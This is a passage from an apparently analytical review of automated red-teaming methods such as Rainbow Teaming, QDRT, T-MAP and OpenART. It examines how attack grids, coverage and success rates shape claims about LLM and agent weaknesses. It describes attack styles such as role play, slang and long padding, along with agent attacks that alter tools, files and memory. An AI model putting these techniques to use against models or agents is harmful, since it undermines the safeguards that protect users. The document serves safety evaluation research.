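Wang and colleagues argue that two prompts can be far apart in both wording and embedding and still be the same attack. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings close together. Earlier methods added a prompt to their training data only if its wording and embedding were far enough from those of existing prompts. The threshold is also hard to choose, since a strict one excludes strong attacks and a loose one admits copies.

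Their experiments support part of this. GFlowNets, which Wang and colleagues say considers only the diversity of embeddings, covered 74% to 80% of the cells, while QDRT covered 96% to 98%, so varied embeddings don't guarantee varied categories. But coverage uses the same categories that QDRT trains for, which gives QDRT an advantage. They don't compare the two methods by embedding distance or self-BLEU, and GFlowNets might have done better on those.

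Category labels have the opposite weakness, because they don't register repetition. Two prompts that differ by one word count as entirely different if that word changes their category. Labels also miss repetition within a cell. QDRT's training buffer has no distance check, and once a cell is full, a new prompt only has to score higher than the weakest one there, so the cell can fill with copies of one strong prompt. Qiao and colleagues' EvoFlint addresses this by making the plans in a cell compete on novelty as well as success, but it again measures novelty as a distance between embeddings.

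Embeddings may also be better at separating topics than tricks. Hossain and colleagues clustered the embeddings of plain harmful requests and conclude that the clusters support their categories of cyberattack. This is useful for checking a risk axis. But if topic also dominates the embedding of a complete attack, two phishing attacks that use unrelated tricks may look more alike than a phishing attack and a malware attack that use the same trick. The categories weren't fully separate, though. Phishing and social engineering had a correlation of about 0.57, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to their shared use of persuasive language.

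*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) groups attacks by what it calls semantic drift, the difference in meaning between a plain harmful request and the complete attack built from it. Comparing the attack with its own request should remove much of the topic and keep the focus on the attack strategy, so the same story wrapped around two requests should produce a similar drift. The idea comes from earlier work by Ball and colleagues, who found that the corresponding difference in a model's internal activations helps distinguish attack strategies.

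This would suit Mitra's attacks, which all carry the same request. It is harder to apply to Rainbow Teaming's safety archive, because the mutator writes and rewrites whole prompts and there is no separate request to subtract. Someone would first have to reconstruct the request from each attack, which could introduce errors. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* also uses the groups to make new attacks more efficient, and a group that is useful for this may not correspond to one weakness.

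Another option is to count reusable ideas. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which studies attacks against agents, counts attack concepts and then tests them on new tasks. The attacking model can learn from earlier attempts while it searches for concepts. During the test, the concepts are fixed and the model gets one attempt per task, so a success can't come from further searching.

The same procedure could work on a grid. A tester would take the trick from one fraud cell and try it once in each of the other nine risk categories. If it worked in eight of them, that one trick could explain successes in nine cells, though the attacks already stored there might work for other reasons.

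### Counting weaknesses by repairing them

Developers will probably find it most useful to group attacks by shared cause, so that two attacks belong together if the same fix stops both. They can't identify causes from the prompts, so they have to infer them from how models respond.

One kind of evidence is whether attacks transfer to other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) took attacks that an early version of its attacking model had found and tried them on different defending models. They didn't always transfer well, which the paper interprets as a sign that the attacker had found diverse strategies specific to each model. This is reasonable evidence that the defenders have different weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about how many weaknesses any one defender has, because a thousand paraphrases of a trick that works on only one model would also fail to transfer.

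*Active Attacks* (2025) comes closer to counting by repair, although its purpose is to find more varied attacks. After each round, it fine-tunes the target to resist the kinds of prompts that just worked. The attacking model then gains little from repeating itself and has to find other weaknesses. An attack that works in the third round works despite two repairs, so it probably relies on a weakness they didn't fix. But a repair may teach the target to refuse only a particular wording, so a new paraphrase would look like a new weakness.

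Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 of their prompts, which reduced the success rate of 300 other prompts from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. So one round of training can stop many attacks. But the training prompts came from complete archives with every risk category and style, so the result can't show which cells share a cause. The 300 other prompts also came from further runs of the same method against the same model, and some may have been close to the training prompts.

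Repairing one style at a time would be more informative. Suppose 90 cells of a 100-cell archive hold working attacks, ten of them in the role-play column. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the target to refuse those ten and retests the other 80. If 60 of those also stop working, they probably share a cause with the role-play attacks, and the archive represents far fewer than 90 separate weaknesses. Repeating this for each of the ten styles, always starting from the original target, would show which columns' attacks stop working together.

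The developer would also have to send each repaired copy harmless role-play requests and harmless questions about the same topics. If the copy refuses those too, the 60 attacks may have stopped working only because it now refuses more requests in general.

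## How does the choice of grid decide which differences can register?

Repairing one style at a time can reveal differences only between styles that have a column in the grid. Rainbow Teaming's safety grid has a column for slang but none for Italian, so its archive can't show whether the target fails more often in Italian than in English, however long the search runs. Before the first attack, a grid's designers determine which differences the archive can show by choosing the axes, the bins along each axis and the inputs the mutator may write.

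### Twelve attacks on two grids

Suppose a search finds twelve successful attacks, all of which use role play. They cover three risk categories (fraud, hacking and self-harm) and four languages (English, Italian, Turkish and Zulu), with one attack for each combination of category and language.

Two testers sort the same set of role-play attacks into different grids. The first uses three risk categories and four attack styles. The attacks fill only the three role-play cells out of 12, so coverage is 25%. The second uses the same risk categories and four languages. The attacks fill all 12 cells, so coverage is 100%.

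Both figures are correct, because the search found working attacks in only one of four styles but in all four languages. If every attack has a quality of 0.9, the QD-score is 2.7 on the first grid and 10.8 on the second. The attack success rate over the elites is 100% on both.

The first grid also discards nine attacks, because each role-play cell keeps only one of its four. The discarded attacks may include the evidence that the target fails in Zulu. A tester could still draw the second grid afterwards if they had logged every attack rather than keeping only the archive.

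A grid with all three axes would keep all twelve attacks, but it would have 48 cells to search instead of 12. With ten languages as a third axis, a run of Rainbow Teaming would have 1,000 cells and about 24 prompts per cell instead of about 240. Designers therefore have to leave out most possible axes.

### Splitting and merging bins

Coverage also changes when only the bins change. The table sorts the twelve attacks by the same two axes each time, risk category and style.

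| Style bins | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and three unused styles | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Role play and "other" | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Role play and six unused styles | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| Two kinds of role play, both found for every risk, and three unused styles | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Merging two cells raises coverage if at least one of them was empty. If both were filled, merging lowers coverage, unless the whole grid was full, in which case coverage stays at 100%. The choice of cells can affect coverage this way without any dishonesty, since a list of categories may be more detailed where the people who wrote it had more ideas.

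Rainbow Teaming and QDRT divide risks so differently that the same attacks can produce very different coverage. Suppose a search finds 40 successful attacks, one in each of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles for each of fraud, hacking, illegal weapons and drugs. They fill 40% of Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells. The definitions that Wang and colleagues use for QDRT put all four topics under non-violent crimes, so if the judges follow those definitions, the same attacks fill ten of QDRT's 154 cells, or 6.5%.

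Rainbow Teaming, in turn, has no rows for defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections or specialised advice. In QDRT, the rows for these topics make up 55 cells, or 36% of the grid.

### What four real grids can show

| Grid | Cells | A difference it can show | A difference it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, safety: risk category × attack style | 100 | Role play works for fraud but not for terrorism | An attack works in one language but not in another |
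| Rainbow Teaming, cybersecurity: tactic × prompt length | 100 | The target helps with reconnaissance only when the prompt is short | Role play works better than a plain request |
| QDRT: risk category × attack style | 154 | A plain request works as well as slang | The target helps with fraud but not with hacking |
| *T-MAP*: risk category × attack style | 64 | The agent leaks data but won't write harmful code | Two successful attacks make the agent use the same tools in the same order |

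Samvelyan and colleagues used both Rainbow Teaming grids on Llama 2-chat 7B. The safety grid puts all cybercrime and hacking in a single row. The cybersecurity grid separates ten tactics, taken from a public MITRE catalogue, but has no axis for attack style. So neither archive can show whether role play works better for reconnaissance than for stealing data.

Length was a useful axis in the trivia experiment, where the baseline left cells empty, particularly those for short questions. If the grid had used only topic and question word, a long question would have been enough to fill each cell, and the gap might not have appeared. An axis is less useful when the search can hardly move along it, which may be the case for prompt length in Mitra's experiments.

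QDRT's extra column for straightforward requests shows a more important difference. A target that answers plain requests for help with a crime will probably answer them in slang too, so every style will seem to work. On Rainbow Teaming's grid, this target could look the same as one that refuses plain requests but has ten separate weaknesses. QDRT's column shows that the first target answers without being tricked.

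### The *T-MAP* grid

*T-MAP* attacks agents, so its risk categories describe the results of an agent's actions: leaking sensitive data, causing property loss, causing physical harm, breaking the law or ethical standards, making systems unavailable, contributing to harmful or vulnerable code, producing unsafe information, and spreading it. Some of its eight styles, such as role play and authority manipulation, also appear in Rainbow Teaming. Others specify the form of the agent's response.

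In the experiments, the agent (GPT-5-mini) received five sets of tools in turn, and each set had its own archive of 64 cells. The baseline in the last column of the table follows Rainbow Teaming and rewrites earlier attacks without analysing the agent's tool calls.

| Tools | Cells with a realized attack, *T-MAP* | Cells with a refused attack, *T-MAP* | Cells with a realized attack, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
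| Code execution | 36 | 9 | 31 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 41 | 10 | 18 |
| Gmail | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Web browser | 24 | 14 | 2 |
| File system | 54 | 1 | 46 |

The tool set is in effect a third axis, which makes 320 cells in total. *T-MAP* realized attacks in 185 of them (58%), and the baseline in 104 (33%). If the five archives were merged, so that a cell counted as successful whenever an attack worked with any tool set, the file system alone would bring *T-MAP* to at least 84% and the baseline to at least 72%. The merged grid also wouldn't show that the browser was much harder to attack than the file system.

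*T-MAP* warns that an attacker could fill most of the archive by applying different styles to a single sequence of tool calls. It therefore also counts the distinct sequences that achieved a harmful goal, and reports an average of 21.8 per tool set. It realized attacks in an average of 37 cells per tool set, so an average of at least 15 cells must repeat a sequence from another cell.

The two counts can rank attackers differently. In the paper's tests in the code-execution environment, several other models replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker, the model that writes the attacks.

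| Model that writes the attacks | Cells with a realized attack | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12 | 7 |

GLM-5.1 is ahead of Gemma when counting cells but well behind when counting tool sequences. The numbers are small, so another run might reverse either order, but they show how much the choice of what to count can matter. Tool sequences also miss some differences. If the agent posts a scam and a false rumour with the same Slack tools, they count as one sequence, although the harm is different.

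Another difference appeared only in a separate measurement, because the 8 × 8 grid has no axis for combining tools from different sets. When the agent had two or three sets of tools at once, 46% of *T-MAP*'s distinct sequences combined tools from more than one set, compared with 14% to 23% for the baselines.

### Attacks that the search can't write

Limits on the input rule out some attacks before a judge scores them. Rainbow Teaming caps generated text at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Some attacks work only because they are longer than that, for example by surrounding a request with so much other material that the target handles it differently. The search can't find these attacks, even if the target would fail every time.

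Adding a length axis wouldn't help, because its longest bin would also end at 256 tokens. An unsuccessful style can leave empty or low-scoring cells in the grid, but prompts that the mutator can't write have no cells, so they don't affect coverage or the QD-score. All 100 cells could therefore hold successful attacks even if no one had tested a prompt longer than 256 tokens.

QDRT limits its attacks more strictly, because Wang and colleagues instruct their attacking models to write a one-line question without special characters. The models are also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which may struggle with some of the styles. The role-play column therefore shows only how the target responds to role play that GPT-2 can write on one line. A target that resists these prompts but fails against a two-page story would have the same column as one that resists both.

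*T-MAP*'s mutator instructions recommend plans of one to four tool calls. This makes sense for finding attacks that work, since every additional call can fail. But it steers the search away from harm that emerges only after dozens of steps.

Samvelyan and colleagues list Rainbow Teaming's fixed, predefined features as a limitation and suggest discovering features and categories automatically in future work. Wang and colleagues state that QDRT can work well with any definition of the categories, but leave its sensitivity to the taxonomy for future work.

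### Why fix the grid at all?

One advantage of a fixed grid is that people can read it. Wang and colleagues argue that the risk category captures what harm an attack elicits and the style captures how. A developer who sees a successful attack under "fraud by role play" knows roughly what went wrong and who should look at it. The developer would learn much less from a distance of 0.3 between two embeddings.

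The grid can also reflect the tester's priorities. A bank that tests its customer chatbot may want ten rows for different kinds of fraud and none for terrorism. Others can examine this choice and object to it before the test begins. If the search generates the categories instead, the bank may end up with fine distinctions between harms it doesn't care about.

A fixed grid makes a test repeatable. After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on attacks from earlier archives, they ran Rainbow Teaming against it again with the same categories. The success rate over the final archive was 39%, down from 92%. If the categories had changed between the runs, part of the drop could have come from the new categories rather than the training.

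Fixing the grid in advance also prevents testers from choosing a flattering one afterwards. Otherwise, they could truthfully report either 25% or 100% coverage for the twelve role-play attacks, depending on the grid. They can still log every attack and publish coverage on several grids, as long as they name the main one beforehand.

### Learning the descriptors

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on finding suitable measures of diversity, including two methods that learn a descriptor instead of using a hand-written one. Grillotti and Cully's AURORA uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. The network receives recordings of what each solution did, such as a robot's sensor readings, and AURORA uses the compressed numbers as the descriptor.

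Quality diversity through human feedback (QDHF), by Ding and colleagues, relies on people's sense of similarity. People look at three solutions and choose which of two is more like the third. A model then learns to place solutions close together when people find them similar.

Both methods could reveal a difference that nobody had named, but what they reveal still depends on their designers' choices. An autoencoder given attack prompts may arrange them mainly by topic or length, because those vary most, while one given the target's responses would arrange the attacks by their results. In QDHF, people shown three attacks may compare them by topic or by the trick they use, depending on the wording of the question. The designers also choose how many dimensions to use and how finely to divide them.

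Learned dimensions also make the results harder to interpret, because someone has to inspect the attacks along each dimension to work out what it represents. If each run trains its own descriptor, 80% coverage in one run and 60% in another are measured on different grids. Comparing the runs would require freezing one trained descriptor and using it for both, which would bring back a fixed grid.

### Species instead of cells

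*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses no predefined grid. Its search groups similar prompts into species and usually picks parents from within these groups. The number of species depends on the prompts the search has found, how it measures similarity, and the rule that turns similarities into groups.

They compare two measures. The first uses embeddings:

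embedding dissimilarity = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The second uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another. It averages the probabilities for both directions and subtracts the result from 1, so two prompts are close only if each seems to imply the other:

implication dissimilarity = 1 − (P(first implies second) + P(second implies first)) / 2

With a threshold of 0.10, two prompts count as similar if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8 or, under the second measure, if the average probability of implication is at least 0.9.

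There are also two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. The chain rule, a version of the DBSCAN clustering algorithm, connects neighbours of neighbours, so if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even if A and C have little in common.

Shelar and Desell applied the four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts, always with a threshold of 0.10.

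| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species | Prompts in no species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The same prompts therefore form anywhere from 10 to 463 species. The two chain settings also differ in how many prompts must lie within the threshold of a given prompt before a group can grow from it. Embeddings require two and implication requires five, counting the prompt itself. The threshold of 0.10 is also not equally strict for both measures. When Shelar and Desell raised the implication threshold to 0.30, where both measures link about the same share of pairs, the largest species under implication still held 96% of the grouped prompts.

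They then ran the search itself ten times with each combination, using Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct as both mutator and target. Implication with chains ended with a median of two species and embeddings with chains ended with 55, but the 50 best prompts from each had the same median score, 0.80. Embeddings with leaders produced the most species, 89, but scored 0.69. Ten runs are too few to rank the grouping rules by score, since the 95% intervals for the differences include zero. More species didn't consistently make the best prompts more varied either.

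Species also have no equivalent of an empty cell. A search that ends with 55 species has no fixed total to compare against, so the count can't be used to tell whether a kind of attack is missing. To find out what their species contained, Shelar and Desell had to label the prompts with the topics of the 50 starting prompts. Among results scoring 0.9 or more, the combination of embeddings and chains had 21 species covering 20 topics. Implication and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt about attacking databases. This difference is clear only because the researchers went back to a fixed list of topics.

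The quality score is another fixed choice, based on the "illicit" category of OpenAI's moderation model with a penalty for refusals. A prompt that elicits hateful text but no illegal advice may score poorly, and the search will then tend to neglect it, whatever its species.

### Changing the agent's surroundings

All the grids so far sort prompts or conversation plans, but someone can also attack an agent without changing the user's request. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a fixed, harmless task while the search changes what the agent finds as it works. The search can alter eight things: the agent's files, instructions, skills, tools, tool servers, short-term memory, plan and long-term memory. A program uses fixed rules to check whether the agent did something unsafe.

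A risk × style grid for prompts would be of little use here. A style judge that receives only the prompt, as QDRT's does, would assign the same style to two attacks that use the same harmless task but alter different files.

OpenART contains 10,513 scenarios from 50 fields of work, with a median of 97 tool calls per task. In 10,000 recorded runs, the agents typically first used altered material 23% of the way through the task and did something unsafe 64% of the way through. The median gap between the two was 37 actions. A test that stopped after a few tool calls would have recorded most of these agents as safe.

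The effect of the environment also depends on how complex the tasks are. Chen and colleagues compared their full search with one that could change only the agent's instructions. The full search raised the success rate by only about 2 or 3 percentage points on simple scenarios, but by more than 17 on the most complex ones. In an arena with only simple tasks, the rest of the environment would therefore have looked almost irrelevant.

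OpenART still searches within fixed limits. Its designers chose the 50 fields, the eight things the search may change and the rules for unsafe behaviour. The rules protect particular information and resources in each scenario, so an agent that did harm in some other way might pass. The search also keeps an archive, with cells based on chosen descriptors such as which parts of the environment an attack changes. Removing this archive lowered the success rate against agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 94.7% to 90.8%, so most attacks worked without it. OpenART mainly reports success rates for each combination of agent and model rather than archive coverage.

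Chen and colleagues also identified five recurring ways in which the agents failed in the recorded runs. In one, an agent checks some content and finds a risk, but doesn't check again when equivalent content reappears in a place it trusts. In another, a tool keeps its name while its function or destination changes, so an agent following its original plan does something it didn't intend. A future grid could use these five mechanisms as an axis, and would then register differences that nobody had listed before the search. But a judge would have to work out the mechanism from a record of about a hundred tool calls, which is probably harder than recognising slang in a one-line question.

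## Can these scores rank attack methods?

Researchers report coverage and the QD-score mainly to show that a new attack method beats an older one. For QDRT, Wang and colleagues put the prompts of five methods into archives with the same 154 cells, used the same judges for all of them, and repeated this for three targets.

QDRT's strongest competitor was GFlowNets. REINFORCE trains the attacking model towards the prompts with the highest reward, while GFlowNets trains it to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally strong prompts should turn up equally often. QDRT uses GFlowNets for its own reinforcement learning and adds the grid in four places:

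1. Before the reinforcement learning, it fine-tunes the attacking model on existing attacks together with their measured risk category and style. The model learns to write an attack for a requested cell.
2. Four copies of the model divide the 11 styles among themselves.
3. The reward includes the judges' probabilities for the requested category and style, and the buffer of earlier prompts that the model also learns from is divided into cells.
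4. Every 400 steps, the copies take turns choosing the style they already write most often, so each one specialises.

### Where QDRT's lead comes from

The table splits each published QD-score into the number of filled cells and their mean quality. The results are rounded. Ruby Teaming is a later version of Rainbow Teaming.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 102.2 (148 cells at 0.69) | 93.9 (151 at 0.62) | 130.2 (151 at 0.86) |
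| GFlowNets | 80.2 (114 at 0.70) | 77.0 (116 at 0.67) | 101.3 (123 at 0.82) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (89 at 0.72) | 63.9 (89 at 0.72) | 81.2 (105 at 0.78) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (89 at 0.51) | 74.8 (126 at 0.59) | 64.6 (83 at 0.78) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (62 at 0.52) | 53.2 (102 at 0.52) | 60.0 (71 at 0.85) |

On Llama, QDRT and GFlowNets have almost the same mean quality, so QDRT's 22-point lead comes entirely from coverage (96% against 74%). On Gemma, QDRT's mean quality is lower, but it still leads because its coverage is higher (98% against 75%). Quality contributes to the lead only on Qwen2.5, where QDRT fills 22.5% more cells and has a 5% higher mean, so quality accounts for about a fifth of the lead.

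In the paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues report average gains over GFlowNets of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage across the three targets. Coverage grew by more than QD-score, so these figures also imply that mean quality fell slightly overall.

However, the two means cover different cells, and the cells that only QDRT filled may be harder. On Llama, QDRT filled 34 more cells than GFlowNets. Suppose it also filled every cell that GFlowNets did. If QDRT's attacks in the 34 extra cells average 0.65, the two methods have the same mean quality in the cells they share. If they average 0.5, QDRT's mean in the shared cells is about 0.75, against 0.70 for GFlowNets. Comparing quality only in the cells that both methods filled would show which method's attacks are better there.

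Ranking by mean quality alone favors methods that stay where attacks are easy. REINFORCE has the highest mean quality on Llama and Gemma, although it covers far fewer cells than QDRT. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms scored better on precision in Mouret and Clune's robot experiment for the same reason.

### Home advantage

QDRT trains on the same categories that are later used to measure its coverage. Llama Guard 3's harm score counts towards the reward for both QDRT and GFlowNets, but only QDRT's reward also rises when the judges recognise the requested risk category and style. The GFlowNets model cannot take a request for a particular category and style, such as an attack about elections in slang.

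In Wang and colleagues' tests, teaching a model the names of the cells was enough to match or beat GFlowNets on coverage, even without reinforcement learning. Plain fine-tuning covered 60% of the cells for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 73% for Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning that also taught the model to write for a requested cell covered 75%, 83% and 82%, compared with 74%, 75% and 80% for GFlowNets after reinforcement learning. The attacks from this fine-tuning were weaker on Llama, with a QD-score of 64.0 against 80.2 for GFlowNets, but on Qwen2.5 the scores were practically equal (101.1 and 101.3).

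QDRT may also have started with an advantage. Wang and colleagues write that all the trained methods began from a model fine-tuned in the same way, but they describe QDRT using the version that learns to write attacks for a requested cell. If they ran that version, QDRT started at 75% coverage on Llama, while GFlowNets started at 60%.

QDRT's lead can't come entirely from being trained toward what these scores measure, though. In a separate experiment on three smaller targets, Wang and colleagues removed QDRT's category rewards and its buffer with cells, leaving several attacking models trained exactly like GFlowNets. This version still had a higher QD-score and coverage than GFlowNets, so training several attackers seems to help by itself.

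A good reply to the objection is that covering these categories is the stated goal. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of red-teaming as producing attacks with a specific harm category and style. The comparison gives a developer who wants an attack for each of the 154 combinations good reason to prefer QDRT.

The result supports a broader claim, that QDRT finds more kinds of weakness, only if this grid captures the kinds that matter. Testing that claim requires a grid that neither method has trained on, such as one with attack styles written by someone else. The prompts already exist, so this would only take new labels. The relabelling test with Qwen3.6 changed the style judge but kept the same 11 styles, so it did not remove this advantage.

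### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of attack methods needs the same grid and judges for every method, and QDRT's has both. It also needs the same number of target queries, because more attempts raise the QD-score even when the average attack gets no better. If an attack's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n attacks in a cell has an expected quality of

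n / (n + 1)

A grid of 100 cells has an expected QD-score of 50 with one attack per cell, 83 with five, and 95 with twenty.

Methods can't be compared fairly by iterations alone, because one may write a single prompt per iteration and another twenty. Comparing them by hours gives another ranking. Wang and colleagues gave QDRT, GFlowNets and REINFORCE the same number of evaluations, but QDRT finished in about 48 hours while the other two took about 112, because QDRT's four attackers can run in parallel.

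The starting data should match too. In this study, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming began with raw benchmark prompts, which had a QD-score of 6.6 on Llama. The trained methods began with prompts that scored 29.6 because they had been improved with PAIR. PAIR is an older method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack. Fine-tuning on these prompts raised the score to 52.2 before any reinforcement learning, while Rainbow Teaming finished its search at 32.1. These results don't show how Rainbow Teaming would have done with the better prompts.

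The number of attacks entering the archive matters just as much. Suppose two methods both spread their prompts evenly over the 154 cells. After n prompts, expected coverage is

1 − (1 − 1/154)^n

If two methods are equally good at finding variety, one that contributes 154 prompts covers 63% of the cells and one that contributes 500 covers 96%. Wang and colleagues don't state how many prompts each method contributed. If they included only Rainbow Teaming's final elites, one per cell, the small number of prompts could by itself explain much of Rainbow Teaming's low coverage.

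Finally, a comparison needs several runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues used five. On Qwen2.5, Ruby Teaming's mean QD-score was 64.6 (standard deviation 32.4) and Rainbow Teaming's was 60.0 (standard deviation 8.3). If scores are roughly normally distributed, one run of Ruby Teaming would beat one run of Rainbow Teaming about 55% of the time. It would beat a run of GFlowNets about 13% of the time, although GFlowNets' average is 37 points higher. Even five runs of each method are not enough to rank Ruby and Rainbow Teaming on this target. On Llama and Gemma the spreads are much smaller, and Ruby Teaming is clearly ahead.

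QDRT's spread across its five runs is at most 2.8 points, and a statistical test found QDRT significantly better than each of the other four methods on both scores and all three targets. So its first place on this grid isn't luck. But the test covers only variation between runs, and all five runs share the same categories, judges and starting data, so a bias in any of these would affect every run.

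### When coverage stops discriminating

When Wang and colleagues varied QDRT's settings on Gemma, coverage reached 98%. Only three of the 154 cells were empty, which left a better method almost no room to increase coverage. The last column gives the score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Attacking models | Steps between reassignments | QD-score | Coverage | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
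| 2 | 400 | 91.3 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 200 | 87.3 | 98% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 400 | 93.9 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 800 | 89.1 | 99% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 400 | 99.6 | 98% | 0.66 |

Coverage varies by three percentage points, or about five cells, across the settings, and the setting with the most coverage has the second-lowest QD-score. The differences in QD-score therefore come almost entirely from quality, whereas in the comparison with GFlowNets they came mostly from coverage. The setting with eight attackers has the highest QD-score, but if each attacker trains for the full 5,000 steps, it also generates four times as many prompts as the setting with two.

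### Ruby Teaming's 20 points

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a memory to Rainbow Teaming. Each cell stores its last three successful mutations and a language model's comments on how well they worked, and the mutator takes these as input when it generates the next attack for that cell. The paper describes the memory as a third dimension of the archive, but it adds no cells to the grid of 11 risk categories and ten styles.

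The Ruby Teaming paper compares its method with Rainbow Teaming by success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, over the 110 elites in each archive. Llama Guard 2 judged harm and counted a response only if it violated the cell's own risk category. Ruby Teaming reached 74% and Rainbow Teaming 54%, a difference of 22 cells. Thirteen of the 22 come from two risk categories, specialised advice (0 successes for Rainbow Teaming, 7 for Ruby Teaming) and privacy (3 and 9). The paper reports no measure of spread for either rate.

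*FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, provides a check on how stable the 54% is. It ran Rainbow Teaming against the same target, with the same mutator (Mistral 7B), the same harm judge and the same kind of grid, and got 49%. The totals are close, but the success counts in some rows differ considerably. Successes fell from 4 to 0 for violent crimes and from 8 to 4 for intellectual property, and rose from 0 to 5 for specialised advice. At least 21 of the 110 cells must have had different results in the two papers.

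Some settings may have differed between the two papers, but random variation could easily account for a difference of this many cells. Rainbow Teaming without a memory produced five of the seven specialised-advice successes that had seemed due to the memory. Toh and colleagues also tried other memory sizes for 1,000 iterations and got 62% with two entries, 65% with three and 49% with four. Either a fourth entry makes the method much worse, or single runs differ by more than ten points. Ruby Teaming's clear lead in two of QDRT's three comparisons is better evidence that the memory helps.

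Toh and colleagues measured diversity as well, using two indices from ecology. If p is a risk category's share of all successes, then

Shannon evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln(number of categories)

Simpson's diversity = 1 − (sum of p²)

Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 on evenness and 0.90 on Simpson's index, and Rainbow Teaming scored 0.89 and 0.87. With 11 risk categories, Simpson's index can't exceed 0.91. Both indices measure only how evenly successes are spread over the categories. An archive with one success in each category would have a perfect evenness of 1, even with a success rate of 10%.

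### What Ferret's lead consists of

Rainbow Teaming, as Pala and colleagues ran it, writes one new prompt per iteration. Their method, Ferret, writes several, discards those that don't fit the requested risk category, and keeps the one with the highest harm score. In the main version, the score comes from a reward model, a language model trained on pairs of attacks to tell which is more harmful. The abstract reports a success rate of 95%, which is 46 percentage points above Rainbow Teaming. A second harm judge, GPT-4, ignored the risk category:

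| Method | Llama 2-chat 7B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Ferret, scored by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |

With GPT-4 as the judge instead of Llama Guard 2, Ferret's lead over Rainbow Teaming shrinks from 46 points to 3 on Llama 2, and Ferret trails by one point on Llama 3. The simplest explanation is that Rainbow Teaming with a small mutator finds harmful responses but often files them under the wrong risk category. Adding the filter to Rainbow Teaming closes 40 of the 46 points, which leaves six to be explained by Ferret's extra prompts and reward model. The filter makes the row labels more trustworthy, but it uses Llama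 Guard 2, which also scores the results, so every method with the filter has an advantage under that judge.

The last row shows how large this advantage can get. When Llama Guard 2 also selects the best prompt, it rates every elite a success, but GPT-4 rates about a quarter of them as failures. Pala and colleagues suspect overfitting to the judge, so they prefer the reward model. They also report each method at the iteration where its Llama Guard 2 rate peaked, which favours methods whose rates fluctuate.

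Pala and colleagues' comparison by running time is fairer than their comparison by iterations, since an iteration takes longer when it produces several prompts. Both methods use the filter here. Under Llama Guard 2, Ferret reached a 75% success rate in 112 minutes and Rainbow Teaming in 202, but the gap was smaller at 90%, which took them 299 and 352 minutes. Under GPT-4, they took 416 and 440 minutes to reach 80%. These times don't appear to include building the reward model, for which the researchers collected 24,000 pairs by running Rainbow Teaming with five prompts per iteration.

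### One baseline, several success rates

Each new method claims to beat Rainbow Teaming, but the Rainbow Teaming it beats is a fresh implementation.

| Who ran Rainbow Teaming | Target | Mutator | Success rate over the elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 2 70B | 92% (GPT-4), 95% (Llama Guard) |
| Toh and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | 54% (Llama Guard 2) |
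| Pala and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | 49% (Llama Guard 2), 92% (GPT-4) |
| Dang and colleagues | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | 54% to 64% (Llama Guard 3) |

Samvelyan reports the original rates as averages over three runs. Toh and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce these rates and attribute this to their mutator, which is a tenth the size of the original. They were right to compare the old and new methods using the same small mutator. But the result then applies to small mutators, and with the original mutator there would be little room for a gain of 20 points.

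### Elites, stored prompts and attempts

Dang and colleagues define the success rate as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. In their method, RainbowPlus, "attempted" can mean at least three things, which give very different success rates for the same experiment. The example uses Ministral-8B with starting prompts from the Do-Not-Answer benchmark. The last row is an estimate because the published number of stored prompts is an average over six datasets.

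| Attacks in the denominator | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring prompt in each cell | up to 100 | 95.6% |
| All stored prompts | about 10,400 | 87.4% |
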